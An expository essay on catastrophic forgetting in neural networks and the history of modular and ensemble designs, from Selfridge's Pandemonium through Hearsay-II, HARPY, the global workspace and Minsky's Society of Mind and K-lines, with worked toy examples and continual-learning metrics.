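# Modular and ensemble architectures and the problem of forgetting, from Pandemonium to mixtures of experts

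## Why networks forget, and what separate modules were expected to change

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on new data. The network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts these weights until the outputs are right. The outputs for many inputs depend on the same weights, so a change that helps with one case can harm another, an effect called interference. Developers usually avoid this by training on old and new data together, and in industry they often retrain the whole network from scratch (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Continual learning is the attempt to let a system learn from data whose distribution changes over time without the expense of retraining on everything.

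One old hope for continual learning is to divide a system into modules, each with its own parameters or procedure, which a designer can use or change largely independently of the rest. If new learning alters only one module, whatever the others contain should be preserved. Systems of parallel modules are much older than the concern about forgetting, going back at least to Pandemonium, a pattern recogniser that Oliver Selfridge described in 1958. Some of the large language models of 2026 are also modular.

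### The addition experiment

Researchers in the 1980s expected new learning to disturb old learning in a network, but they didn't know how badly. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this with the sums that children learn first.

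*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes McCloskey and Cohen's network in detail. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three neighbouring units in a row of twelve represented each digit, so 3 and 4 shared two units. Four other input units coded the arithmetical operation. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network by backpropagation, the standard procedure, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and corrects the weight accordingly.

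McCloskey and Cohen first trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it on the "twos". Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. The same network learned the sums without trouble when McCloskey and Cohen drew them in random order from the whole set, so the loss came from the order of training and not from a shortage of capacity.

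Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 ones and 16 twos that had no sums in common. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They were less sure that this forgetting was "catastrophic". When they retrained the network on the ones together with a new set of "threes", accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so the weights had evidently retained something about the ones. They attributed the forgetting to the rigid schedule of training on all of one block and then all of the next, which they thought bore little resemblance to how children learn.

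That diagnosis suggests a remedy, now called replay, which mixes stored or generated old examples into the new training data. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, tried an early form of it on small networks that had to reproduce random patterns. Learning the patterns strictly one at a time left the network worse at recall than before any training. Rehearsing three or four randomly chosen old patterns with each new one greatly reduced the interference. But replay requires keeping the old data or generating substitutes, and the amount of rehearsal grows with the amount there is to remember.

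### Overlap, and the price of removing it

The usual explanation of these results is that the network's representations overlap. It comes from French (1991), *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. A look-up table has no overlap because it stores each fact in its own row, so adding a row leaves the others unchanged. But it cannot generalise, so it has no answer to 4+5 unless it has an entry for 4+5. A standard network represents each input as a pattern of activity across its hidden units, and every unit takes part in many patterns. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also means that learning new patterns can disrupt old ones.

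French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of each hidden unit's two activities and averaging over the units. If one input produces the activities (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. To reduce overlap, French devised "activation sharpening", which slightly raises the activity of the one or two most active hidden units during training, lowers the activity of the rest, and adjusts the weights to match. French tested it on a network with eight hidden units that learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. Without sharpening, the network needed an average of 330 training cycles to recover one of the original eleven. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. Sharpening four gave almost no benefit (326 cycles), as one would expect if overlap causes forgetting.

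Murre reviewed the remedies that other researchers had proposed by 1992 and concluded that all the successful ones reduced or circumvented overlap in the hidden layer. Enlarging that layer did not help, and going from 5 hidden units to 20 made recall slightly worse, if anything. About half the units are normally active for any given pattern, and two shared active units can be enough to erase nearly all of an earlier pattern, so a larger layer only adds units where patterns can overlap. For modules, this implies that extra capacity protects old learning only if something confines new learning to it.

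It is less clear whether reducing overlap must worsen generalisation. French thought the trade-off was inevitable. At a later workshop, which French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations in which sharpening reduced interference without impairing generalisation. Methods that narrowed the range of inputs each hidden unit responds to did impair it. Sharpening failed on large data sets, however, because a few highly active units can form only a limited number of distinct patterns.

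Forgetting is part of a broader problem, the stability-plasticity trade-off. The more firmly a system protects what it has learned, the harder it is for the system to learn anything new. Freezing, the extreme case, prevents later training from changing a module's weights, so the module can neither forget nor improve.

### Two tasks and two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, start both weights at zero, and let training reduce the squared error (the square of the gap between output and target) in small steps. Task A has one input, (1, 1), with target 2. Both weights affect the output equally, so they rise together, and training stops when both equal 1. Task B has one input, (1, 0), with target 0. The model outputs 1, which is too high. Only the first weight affects the output for this input, so training lowers that weight to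 0 and leaves the other at 1. On task A, the model now outputs 1 instead of 2, and its squared error has risen from 0 to 1.

This forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks and training on the two inputs in alternation would find them. The example is a small version of the addition experiment. It also illustrates French's point at the level of the inputs, since training on B harms A because (1, 1) and (1, 0) both use the first weight. If B's input had been (1, −1), the changes to the two weights would have cancelled out on A, whatever B's target.

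If each task instead has its own module with two weights, a router determines which module handles an input and with what weight. A's module ends at (1, 1) as before. B's module starts at (0, 0), where its output on B is already correct, and stays there. If the router sends A to A's module, the error on A remains 0 however long training on B continues. If it sends A to B's module, the output is 0 and the squared error is 4, which is four times the shared model's error, because the shared weights still gave half of the correct output for A. If the router misdirects A with probability $p$, the expected squared error on A is $4p$, so the modules have a lower expected error on A than the shared model only while $p$ is below one quarter.

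Modules therefore move part of the problem to the router. A fixed routing rule will not forget, but it may be a poor rule. A router that learns has its own weights, which are subject to interference like any others.

### What information comes with the data

How hard the routing is depends on what the system receives along with its inputs. The usual illustration is Split MNIST, which divides images of handwritten digits into a sequence of five tasks with two digits each. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three ways of testing a system on such a sequence, and the differences matter a great deal for modular designs.

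In task-incremental learning, a task label comes with every test image. The system has to say whether a picture from the "2 or 3" task shows a 2 or a 3, and the router only has to read the label. As van de Ven and colleagues note, using a separate network for each task then prevents forgetting entirely, and the real challenge is to improve on that wasteful solution by using what is learned on one task to improve performance on others. In domain-incremental learning there is no task label, but the question stays the same from task to task, for instance whether the digit is odd or even, so the system can answer without identifying the task.

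Class-incremental learning is harder than task-incremental learning because the system has to pick the right digit out of all ten, which means inferring the task as well as solving it. Five modules that each separate one pair of digits cannot simply be combined into a ten-digit classifier, since none of them has been trained to distinguish a 3 from an 8. A forgetting score from the task-incremental version of a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on the class-incremental version. Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović (2021), in *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning*, complain that different researchers use the name "split MNIST" for both versions.

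Problems also differ in how the training data arrive. In the standard setup, one task stops and the next begins, often with a signal at the boundary. In the task-free setting, the system gets no such signal, and there may be no clean boundary. Van de Ven and colleagues write each training example as a draw from the mixture $\sum_t \pi_t \mathcal{D}_t$, where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data distribution of task $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the probability of that task at that moment. At a sharp boundary, one $\pi_t$ jumps to 1 and the others go to 0. In a task-free stream, the probabilities can change gradually. Shanahan and colleagues, for example, let each digit's probability rise and fall along a bell curve, so that one class blends into the next. This causes problems for any design that waits for a boundary before it freezes or adds a module. This distinction is independent of the one between the three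 kinds of test, so a task-free stream can precede any of them.

### Keeping score

The common measures all start from a table whose entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | | |
| Task 2 | 95% | 90% | |
| Task 3 | 80% | 85% | 90% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 85%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, that is, with the accuracy on each task just after the system learned it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the measure, which for $T$ tasks is

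$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

In the example it is (−10 − 5)/2 = −7.5 percentage points, and the minus sign means forgetting. The measure called simply "forgetting" takes the best accuracy the system ever had on a task and subtracts the final accuracy:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_i R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right).$$

That gives (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points. The result is larger because task 1 reached its best score, 95%, only after training on task 2. For task-free streams, Shanahan and colleagues do the same calculation for each class, using its best accuracy at any point in training.

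Papers also define backward transfer differently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on continual learning for malicious code analysis, averages it over every pair of an earlier and a later task, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use only the final row. On the invented table, *FreeMOCA*'s definition gives −3.3 instead of −7.5, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing figures from different papers.

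A method can also get a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that a method that holds back learning on the current task may score well on backward transfer and still end with low accuracy. In tests by Shanahan and colleagues on a sequence of 100 image classes, a single-classifier baseline forgot only 3.5 points, but its final accuracy was 1.9%, barely above chance.

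When each task has its own network and the task labels are correct, backward transfer is exactly zero, because learning a new task doesn't change the earlier networks. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer as the gain on a new task over a network trained on that task alone. By that definition, forward transfer is also zero, because the networks share nothing. None of these measures would detect the quick recovery that Hetherington and Seidenberg observed, since they all count correct answers and ignore what remains in the weights.

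### Three claims and a family tree

Protection from interference is only one reason to build with modules. Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed an ensemble of simple classifiers as a remedy for forgetting, set out the wider case for modules in three maxims.

Separate modules were expected to help through competition, co-operation and collectivity. The claim of specialisation is that when modules compete to be selected, they come to specialise in different contexts, and the right specialist will outperform a generalist. The claim of compositionality is that modules specialising in different aspects of a situation can co-operate by combining their expertise, which helps with cases the system has not met before. Collectivity, or collective aggregation, is the claim that the pooled contributions of a diverse set of modules do better than any single monolithic process could.

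None of the three maxims mentions forgetting, but each would need certain conditions to hold when tasks arrive in sequence. A specialist is useful only if the router can still find it after later training. Modules that worked together have to stay compatible while some of them change. Pooling may give no protection in a case as small as the two-task example. Averaging the two modules' outputs on A gives 1, for a squared error of 1, the same as the shared model's. On B the average is 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, whereas the shared model made no error. However, two modules make a very small pool, and neither had learned the other's task.

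Shanahan and colleagues also trace ensemble methods back to Pandemonium, and group them with Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the blackboard systems of the 1980s, mixtures of experts (models whose output combines several networks, weighted or selected by a router) and the global workspace architecture. All of these have parallel, largely independent parts that compete or co-operate to settle what the system does. But Shanahan and colleagues drew this lineage in retrospect, and most of the early systems were designed for other problems. Selfridge published Pandemonium in 1958, 31 years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper. Pandemonium may still turn out to resist forgetting, but its place in this lineage is not evidence that it does.

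Some researchers in the 1990s connected modularity with forgetting. Brashers-Krug and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1994), found that people learning movements showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others, and they considered modular networks well suited to learning several mappings from input to output. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, split a network into an early area for new learning and an area for long-term storage. French argued that the split was not enough by itself, because new material could still wipe out the old, however slowly it passed into storage, unless the two were interleaved. French's system therefore relies on replay. It feeds random inputs through the storage area, records the outputs, and trains the early area on these made-up pairs along with each new pattern.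 The early area's weights replace the stored ones only after this training.

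## Pandemonium and the blackboard systems, 1958 to 1988

In Pandemonium, many simple units work in parallel, and the one with the strongest evidence determines the answer. Selfridge presented the design in November 1958 at a symposium at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Selfridge (1959) aimed it at problems that nobody could specify adequately in advance. One example was a typewriter that takes dictation, which many people had tried and failed to build, and Selfridge was careful not to promise one.

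Selfridge gave two reasons for processing data in parallel. It is often easier and more natural, and an assembly of "quasi-independent modules" is easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact immediately and in complex ways. The second reason is close to the later hope that modularity would protect against forgetting, but it is a weaker claim, because a machine that is easy to modify can still lose abilities when it is modified.

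### From features to shrieks

Selfridge called the units demons and arranged them in four levels. Data demons hold the input, such as the image of a letter. Computational demons, or subdemons, each measure one feature of the input, for instance how clearly it contains a slanting stroke. Each cognitive demon stands for one possible answer. It adds up the features, with a weight for how much each one counts for or against that answer, and Selfridge called the total its shriek. The decision demon picks the answer with the loudest shriek. If $d_i$ is the output of computational demon $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight that cognitive demon $j$ gives it, the shriek is

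$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, d_i.$$

Here are some invented weights for a small Pandemonium that has to tell P, R and K apart.

| Cognitive demon | Upright stroke | Closed bowl | Slanting leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A clean R has all three features, so each computational demon outputs 1. The shrieks are 1 for P, 3 for R and 1 for K, and R wins easily. If the writer leaves the bowl slightly open and the leg faint, the outputs might be 1, 0.9 and 0.4. R's shriek then falls to 2.3 and P's rises to 2.0, so R wins only narrowly.

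Pandemonium learns in two ways. First, it adjusts its weights by hill-climbing, changing them slightly, keeping the change if its score on examples improves, and repeating until no small change helps. Second, it replaces features. Once the weights have settled, it calculates the worth of each computational demon by summing the absolute values of that demon's weights across all the cognitive demons. It discards the demons of little worth, makes new ones by altering or combining the survivors, and adjusts the weights again. Selfridge compared this to natural selection.

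In the table, the upright stroke has a worth of 3 and the other two features have a worth of 5 each, so the machine would discard the upright stroke first. That would do no harm, because the stroke adds the same amount to all three shrieks and so never affects which is loudest.

### What the demons share

Each cognitive demon has its own weights, so training the P demon doesn't change the R demon's weights. This seems to be the insulation that modules were supposed to provide, but forgetting can still happen, either because the cognitive demons compete with one another or because they use the same features.

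Suppose the three-letter machine is trained for a while only on Ps, some with a smudge where an R would have its leg. For a smudged P with outputs 1, 0.9 and 0.6, P's shriek is 1.6 and R's is 2.5, so the machine answers R. Raising P's weight for the leg from −2 to 0 corrects the mistake, because P's shriek rises to 2.8. The training data contains no Rs, so this change causes no errors during training. But when the machine sees the R with the faint leg again, P's shriek is 2.8 and R's is still 2.3. The machine has forgotten how to read that R, although R's weights have not changed.

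The same change reduces the worth of the leg feature from 5 to 3, equal to that of the upright stroke, so the machine may now discard the leg feature. If its replacement doesn't respond to any of the three letters, a clean P and a clean R produce identical outputs, and no set of weights can separate them. K would also end in a three-way tie. Replacing one shared subdemon can disturb every answer that relied on it. Selfridge's procedure adjusts the weights after each replacement, but this can repair the damage only if the old letters are still in the training data and the remaining features can distinguish them.

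Sharing features also has an advantage, because a cognitive demon for a new letter can use the ones the machine already has. This is a simple form of compositionality. Giving each letter its own features would protect the old letters better, but each new letter would then need an entirely new set.

Early results gave some support to the design. In 1960 Doyle built a recogniser for hand-printed letters along these lines, with more than 30 complex feature analysers. After training on several hundred letters, it identified nearly 90% of unfamiliar ones. Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, reviewed Doyle's program among several that combined separate, self-adjusting operators with powerful built-in ones. They thought such programs had become easier to write and modify, but knew of no published results showing that they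 were more powerful than cruder programs that used individual cells of the image as their "demons". Their assessment supports Selfridge's argument about modification, but leaves the claim that specialists outperform simpler designs unproven.

### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Pandemonium passes information in one direction, from the image up to the decision. If the surrounding word makes R far more likely than P, a cognitive demon cannot use that fact. This limitation is serious for speech, because listeners often work out an unclear sound from the words around it. The researchers who built Hearsay-II at Carnegie-Mellon University between 1973 and 1976 therefore wanted modules that could work in both directions.

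Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes the system's modules as independent programs called knowledge sources. Each had a condition that specified when it could contribute and an action that made the contribution. For example, one proposed words from syllables, and another predicted which words the grammar would allow next.

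The knowledge sources communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, which had separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, such as "the word *any* occurs between 0.24 and 0.49 seconds", with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. When one knowledge source added or changed a hypothesis, it could satisfy another source's condition. Two hypotheses competed if they gave incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound, and co-operated if they could form part of the same longer reading.

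Many knowledge sources were usually ready to act at once, and running them all would have taken far too long. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be, based on the hypotheses that had triggered it, the changes it was likely to make, and how good the existing hypotheses were for that part of the utterance. It then ran the action with the highest priority. This is roughly the job of a router, except that the scheduler chose an action at every step instead of assigning the whole input to one module.

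Erman and colleagues describe how the system handled the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first knowledge sources divided the sound into segments, proposed syllables, and then proposed 90 words. Only four of these were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another knowledge source assembled the more promising words into four short sequences to build on. Two were correct, "are" at the start (rated 97) and "and Feldman" at the end (90). The other two were "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

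The system then tried to extend these sequences. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's builders, rated highest at 85. The correct word, "any", rated only 65. The scheduler tried the other sequences before pursuing "are Reddy". Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", the best match was "Feigenbaum", at 80. It rated lower than "Reddy" but covered a much longer stretch of sound, so the scheduler gave it priority.

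From there the system worked backwards to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" and then found that "any" fitted in front. Because "any" was also the last word of another phrase on the blackboard, "are any", the system merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85, which let it drop several dozen competing hypotheses. After checking the remaining alternatives, including "are Reddy cited by", it accepted the sentence and turned it into a database query. The system had rated "any" below "Reddy" on sound alone, but chose it because it fitted with what other modules had found.

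This is better evidence for compositionality than Pandemonium provided, since modules written by different people combined their partial results to interpret a sentence that no module could have interpreted alone. On 23 new sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II got the meaning wrong 9% of the time, which is only two sentences, and at least one word wrong 19% of the time. The gains from combining also depended on how much the grammar ruled out. About 80% of the merged phrases were correct under the grammar used for most tests, but only about 35% under more complex grammars.

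### Adding a module, and the rival without modules

The project produced about 40 knowledge sources, each developed by one or two people over two months to three years. Erman and colleagues found it relatively easy to try different combinations by adding or removing individual sources. The first complete combination, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of just 250 words. By September they had the substantially different version described above. Later they replaced the two knowledge sources that proposed syllables and words with a single one that was faster and more accurate.

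The shared blackboard helped here because a new knowledge source only had to read and write hypotheses in a standard form. In HWIM, a rival speech system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, modules called each other directly and exchanged data in their own formats. Adding a module meant either adopting one of those formats or changing the modules that would use the new module. But the designers of a third system, at the Stanford Research Institute, believed that modules could guide one another much better if some communication was direct.

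Adding a knowledge source to Hearsay-II erased nothing from the others, because they were mostly rules and procedures that people had written. This is no evidence that trained networks would be equally safe. Some parts of Hearsay-II did learn from data. An offline program worked out the rules for recognising syllables from labelled recordings, and 20 to 30 training sentences tuned the system to a speaker. The researchers also chose scheduling settings by watching practice runs, but did not adjust them during tests. The learned parts were in effect frozen during use.

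Replacing one module could cause trouble even if the others were frozen. The knowledge source that built word sequences used statistics about its own past behaviour, which depended on the words and ratings it received from lower levels. A better word recogniser could make those statistics out of date without changing the module that held them. A trained system can have the same problem when one module changes and the modules that use its output do not.

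The speech project also produced a direct test of whether many modules do better than one unified system. HARPY, another Carnegie-Mellon program, combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how adjoining words affect each other into one network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network represented a possible utterance. HARPY compared the recording with the network from left to right, keeping only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far. It used the same grammar and method of dividing up the sound as Hearsay-II, which makes the comparison between them unusually fair.

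At the official end of the project, HARPY misinterpreted 5% of sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues gave three reasons. HARPY's efficient search could keep more alternatives open and was less likely to drop the right one early. Its rules for the joins between words were better. It had also had more debugging and tuning, partly because its tests took less computation. The result counts against the broad claim that a diverse collection of modules will outperform any single process. It doesn't show that a unified system must win, because only the first reason concerns the architecture, and the second was an accident of how the two systems developed.

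HARPY was hard to change. Its network took 13 hours to compile for this vocabulary, and every new kind of knowledge had to fit a rigid format. Erman and colleagues thought that HARPY's structure was excellent for a restricted task with a simple language, and that Hearsay-II's flexibility outweighed its drawbacks while developers were still looking for a good method. Continual learning is more like the second situation, because the task keeps changing. This is a reason to want modules even when they are less accurate on a fixed test, provided that changing them leaves the rest of the system working.

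### Deciding which module acts next

In her 1986 survey of blackboard systems, Penny Nii compares the general design to people solving a jigsaw puzzle on a large board. Each person holds some of the pieces, watches the board, and steps forward when a piece fits. They do not need to speak to one another or agree on an order in advance. But if only one person can reach the board at a time, someone has to choose who goes next. Nii therefore divides a blackboard system into three components: the knowledge sources, the blackboard and some form of control. Groups of language models can share a blackboard in much the same way.

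How Hearsay-II chose its next action made a large difference to its performance. In one experiment, Erman and colleagues compared the usual scheduler with a procedure that ran every available action in each cycle. The scheduler reduced the share of sentences with a word error from 48% to 29% and took less than half the processing time. In another experiment, the error rate was 33% when the system started from the most promising word sequences anywhere in the utterance, and 53% when it started from single words at the beginning and worked to the right.

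But choosing the most promising action works only if the ratings are reliable. An earlier version of Hearsay-II let good hypotheses about sounds and syllables trigger further work immediately, and the researchers found that this did harm. Even at the word level, the first set of hypotheses included only about 75% of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth against some 20 competitors. So the later version finished all its lower-level work before it began to choose. It also started from sequences of several words, because their ratings were more reliable than those of single words. Unreliable ratings did the same kind of harm here as the misdirecting router did in the two-task example.

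In *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985), Barbara Hayes-Roth took up this "control problem" of deciding which of its possible actions a system should carry out at each point. Hayes-Roth treated it as a problem for a blackboard system in its own right. One blackboard held partial solutions to the task, and a second held decisions about strategy, such as which part of the problem to concentrate on. Separate control knowledge sources could add to or change the second blackboard while the system worked, and a simple scheduler followed the current strategy.

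Balzer et al. (1980), in *HEARSAY-II*, had already moved in the same direction with Hearsay-III, which extended the framework for use in other fields and kept its scheduling decisions on a separate blackboard. Hearsay-II itself had a few knowledge sources that set policy for others. One controlled how many words the word recogniser could propose, and a small change to it was enough to make the whole system work from left to right.

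Putting control into modules makes it easier to inspect and change but does not protect it from later learning, since a new strategy can stop the system from using a module that still works. In these systems, people wrote the strategies and could correct them. A system that learns its own strategy from a changing stream of tasks would also have to keep the strategies its older modules depend on.

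### The global workspace

In 1986 Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents. Two years later the psychologist Bernard Baars used an arrangement similar to a blackboard system to explain human consciousness. In Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processors do most of the brain's work, in parallel and outside consciousness. They compete, alone or in coalitions, for access to a workspace with very limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning message to all the other processors, and the contents of consciousness correspond to that message. Baars acknowledged Hearsay as one of the models for the theory.

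The theory combines elements of both earlier designs. Specialists compete, as in Pandemonium, but the winner's message goes back to the competitors and can start the next round, whereas Selfridge's decision demon only gives an answer. John Jackson had extended Pandemonium in a similar way in 1987, with demons in the stands of an arena who join those on the playing field when something there excites them enough. As on a blackboard, the specialists communicate without addressing one another directly, but Baars's workspace holds one consistent message at a time, while Hearsay-II's blackboard could hold dozens of incompatible hypotheses at once.

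Specialists compete for the limited channel, and a broadcast lets them recruit others for a problem that none of them can solve alone. One message or coalition wins, so the system does not pool opinions by averaging or voting. Baars's evidence came from comparisons between conscious and unconscious processes in people, so it gives little indication of how accurately an artificial system of this kind would perform or how much it would retain. If the processors learn, training that changes the form of one processor's messages can disrupt every other processor that has learned to use them. Hearsay-II largely avoided this problem because its designers had fixed the form of the hypotheses in advance.

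## The Society of Mind and Minsky's case for insulation, 1970s to 1988

In Marvin Minsky's theory of the Society of Mind, the parts of a mind have no common format like Hearsay-II's. They mostly cannot interpret one another's signals but have to use one another anyway. Minsky began work on the theory in the early 1970s with Seymour Papert, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and published it as a book, *The Society of Mind*, in 1986. The theory is chiefly about how people think. But in *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, which had funded the work, Minsky (1988) argued that learning systems need barriers between their parts as well as connections, for a reason very close to what researchers now call interference.

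### The block-building robot

In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. Its task was to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the Society of Mind theory back to this project, which needed hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp.

Minsky (1996) recalled in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"* that each researcher began with a single method. One method found the edges of an object and pieced them together. It failed when edges were hidden or faint, or when they belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another used texture and shading to find whole surfaces, but it worked only some of the time. Vision alone was rarely enough to determine an object's shape, so the robot also had to use knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. Combining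 several methods made the robot more robust, but by Minsky's account neither it nor its descendants ever became really reliable.

Minsky concluded that different methods suit different situations, that none is best overall, and that the real problem is managing them. This is only anecdotal support for specialisation, since Minsky gave no figures, and HARPY's win over Hearsay-II counts against it.

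### Agents, agencies and managers

Minsky uses "agent" for any component of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, roughly the size of a subroutine in a computer program. An agency is a group of agents that together do something none of them could do alone. The same thing can be described either way. Grasp is an agent when we only need to know that it picks up blocks, and an agency when we study how it moves each finger. Singh warns against taking the word "society" too literally, because people are general-purpose and agents are highly specialised. The language models that researchers now set to debate one another are also general-purpose, unlike Minsky's agents.

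Agencies develop their own internal codes as they specialise, so one cannot make sense of what goes on inside another. Minsky therefore thought that co-operation mattered less than exploitation, by which he meant learning to use another agency for its effects without any information about how it produces them. Some agencies act as managers that settle conflicts over limited resources. A manager works only with summaries from its subordinates, since the full details would overwhelm it.

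The summaries also limit the number of connections. A network of 1,000 units, all connected to one another, has 499,500 connections. If the same units form 100 agencies of ten, they need only 4,500 connections inside the agencies, plus a few between them. Minsky conjectured that the number of connections per processor would level off as such a system grew, but admitted he had no formal theory of when this would happen.

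Summaries also give some protection during learning. If training changes the inside of Grasp, but Grasp still picks up blocks and reports success in the same way, its manager doesn't need to relearn anything. The protection ends when training changes what Grasp does or how it reports, a risk that Hearsay-II's modules also faced.

According to Singh, when two agents disagree, a manager following the theory's "Principle of Non-Compromise" looks for a third agent with a different perspective instead of averaging the two or weighing one against the other. Minsky similarly complained that learned weights that compromise across many contexts give average rather than the best performance in each. The Society of Mind therefore fits the claims of specialisation and compositionality but partly contradicts the claim of collective aggregation, even though it has more members than any other system in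 this lineage.

### Making a K-line and using it again

A K-line, short for "knowledge-line", is the theory's unit of memory. In *K-Lines*, Minsky (1979) proposed that remembering an idea means recreating part of the mental state in which it arose. When someone solves a problem, a new K-line attaches to the agents active at that moment, and activating it later turns those agents on again. *The Society of Mind* (section 8.1, *K-Lines*) illustrates this with an analogy from Kenneth Haase, then a student at MIT. Someone who covers their hands in red paint before repairing a bicycle will leave red marks on every tool they use, and can take out all the red tools before the next repair. If each kind of job has its own colour, some tools will end up with several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

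Suppose a small builder has five agents. Find-edges locates blocks, Grasp and Lift pick them up, Stack puts a block directly on the one below, and Span lays a block across two others. The builder makes a tower using every agent except Span, and a K-line called kP attaches itself to those four. The next day the builder has to make an arch, and Find-edges, Grasp and Span are active. Another part of the system detects that the arch resembles the tower and activates kP. This turns on Lift, which is useful, and Stack, which conflicts with Span because the hand cannot place one block in two ways at once.

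The book's next section, *8.2 Re-membering*, considers three policies for such conflicts. In this invented example they have the following results.

| Policy | Agents left active |
|---|---|
| The remembered agents take priority | Find-edges, Grasp, Lift, Stack |
| The present agents take priority | Find-edges, Grasp, Lift, Span |
| Both sides of the conflict are suppressed | Find-edges, Grasp, Lift |

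Minsky worried that under the first policy a memory could wipe out work already done on the present problem, as it does here by turning off Span. The second policy gives the builder what it needs. The third leaves it unable to place the block until another agent supplies a way. But no simple policy will always select the most helpful agents. Conflicts are also less likely when K-lines connect to separate parts of the mind. In *8.4 Partial Mental States*, Minsky points out that a small white ball is easy to imagine because its properties involve unrelated agents, whereas a round square makes conflicting demands on the same agents.

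If the second policy applies and the arch stands up, a new K-line, kQ, attaches to Find-edges, Grasp, Lift and Span. This does not alter kP's links or the procedures inside the five agents, so activating kP will still bring back the method for building a tower. In this respect K-lines are like the rows of French's look-up table. Unlike those rows, they can help with a new problem, because the agents they link to can work in other combinations.

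This protection depends on two things that the K-line does not provide. First, something has to choose the right K-line, as a router would, and Minsky says only that something in the mind "suspects" a similarity. Singh lists retrieving an appropriate K-line among the questions the theory left open, and credits case-based reasoning, a later field that solves new problems by adapting old solutions, with taking it up. Second, the agents have to stay the same. If Grasp changes its grip to suit the long block on top of the arch, kP will still activate Grasp, but Grasp will act differently. Pandemonium's shared features had the same weakness.

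Minsky's book partly answers the second difficulty. In *8.11 Layers of Societies*, K-lines form layers, and each new layer learns to exploit the skills of the layer before it. Once a layer has acquired a substantial skill, it tends to stop changing, and the next layer begins to learn. This is close to freezing and has the same drawback. Minsky was more flexible in the 1988 report. He recommended working on one layer of a network at a time while holding the others fixed, but expected each new layer to make it possible to refine the earlier ones.

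### One gene for the heart and the brain

Minsky's argument for insulation starts with an imaginary animal. A mutation gives it a gene for a substance, S, that does vital work in both the heart and the brain. The animal's descendants can do more with fewer resources, so natural selection spreads the gene and improves it. But once S has become the best available compromise between its two jobs, almost any change that helps one organ will harm the other, so the gene that was useful at first becomes a long-term obstacle to further improvement.

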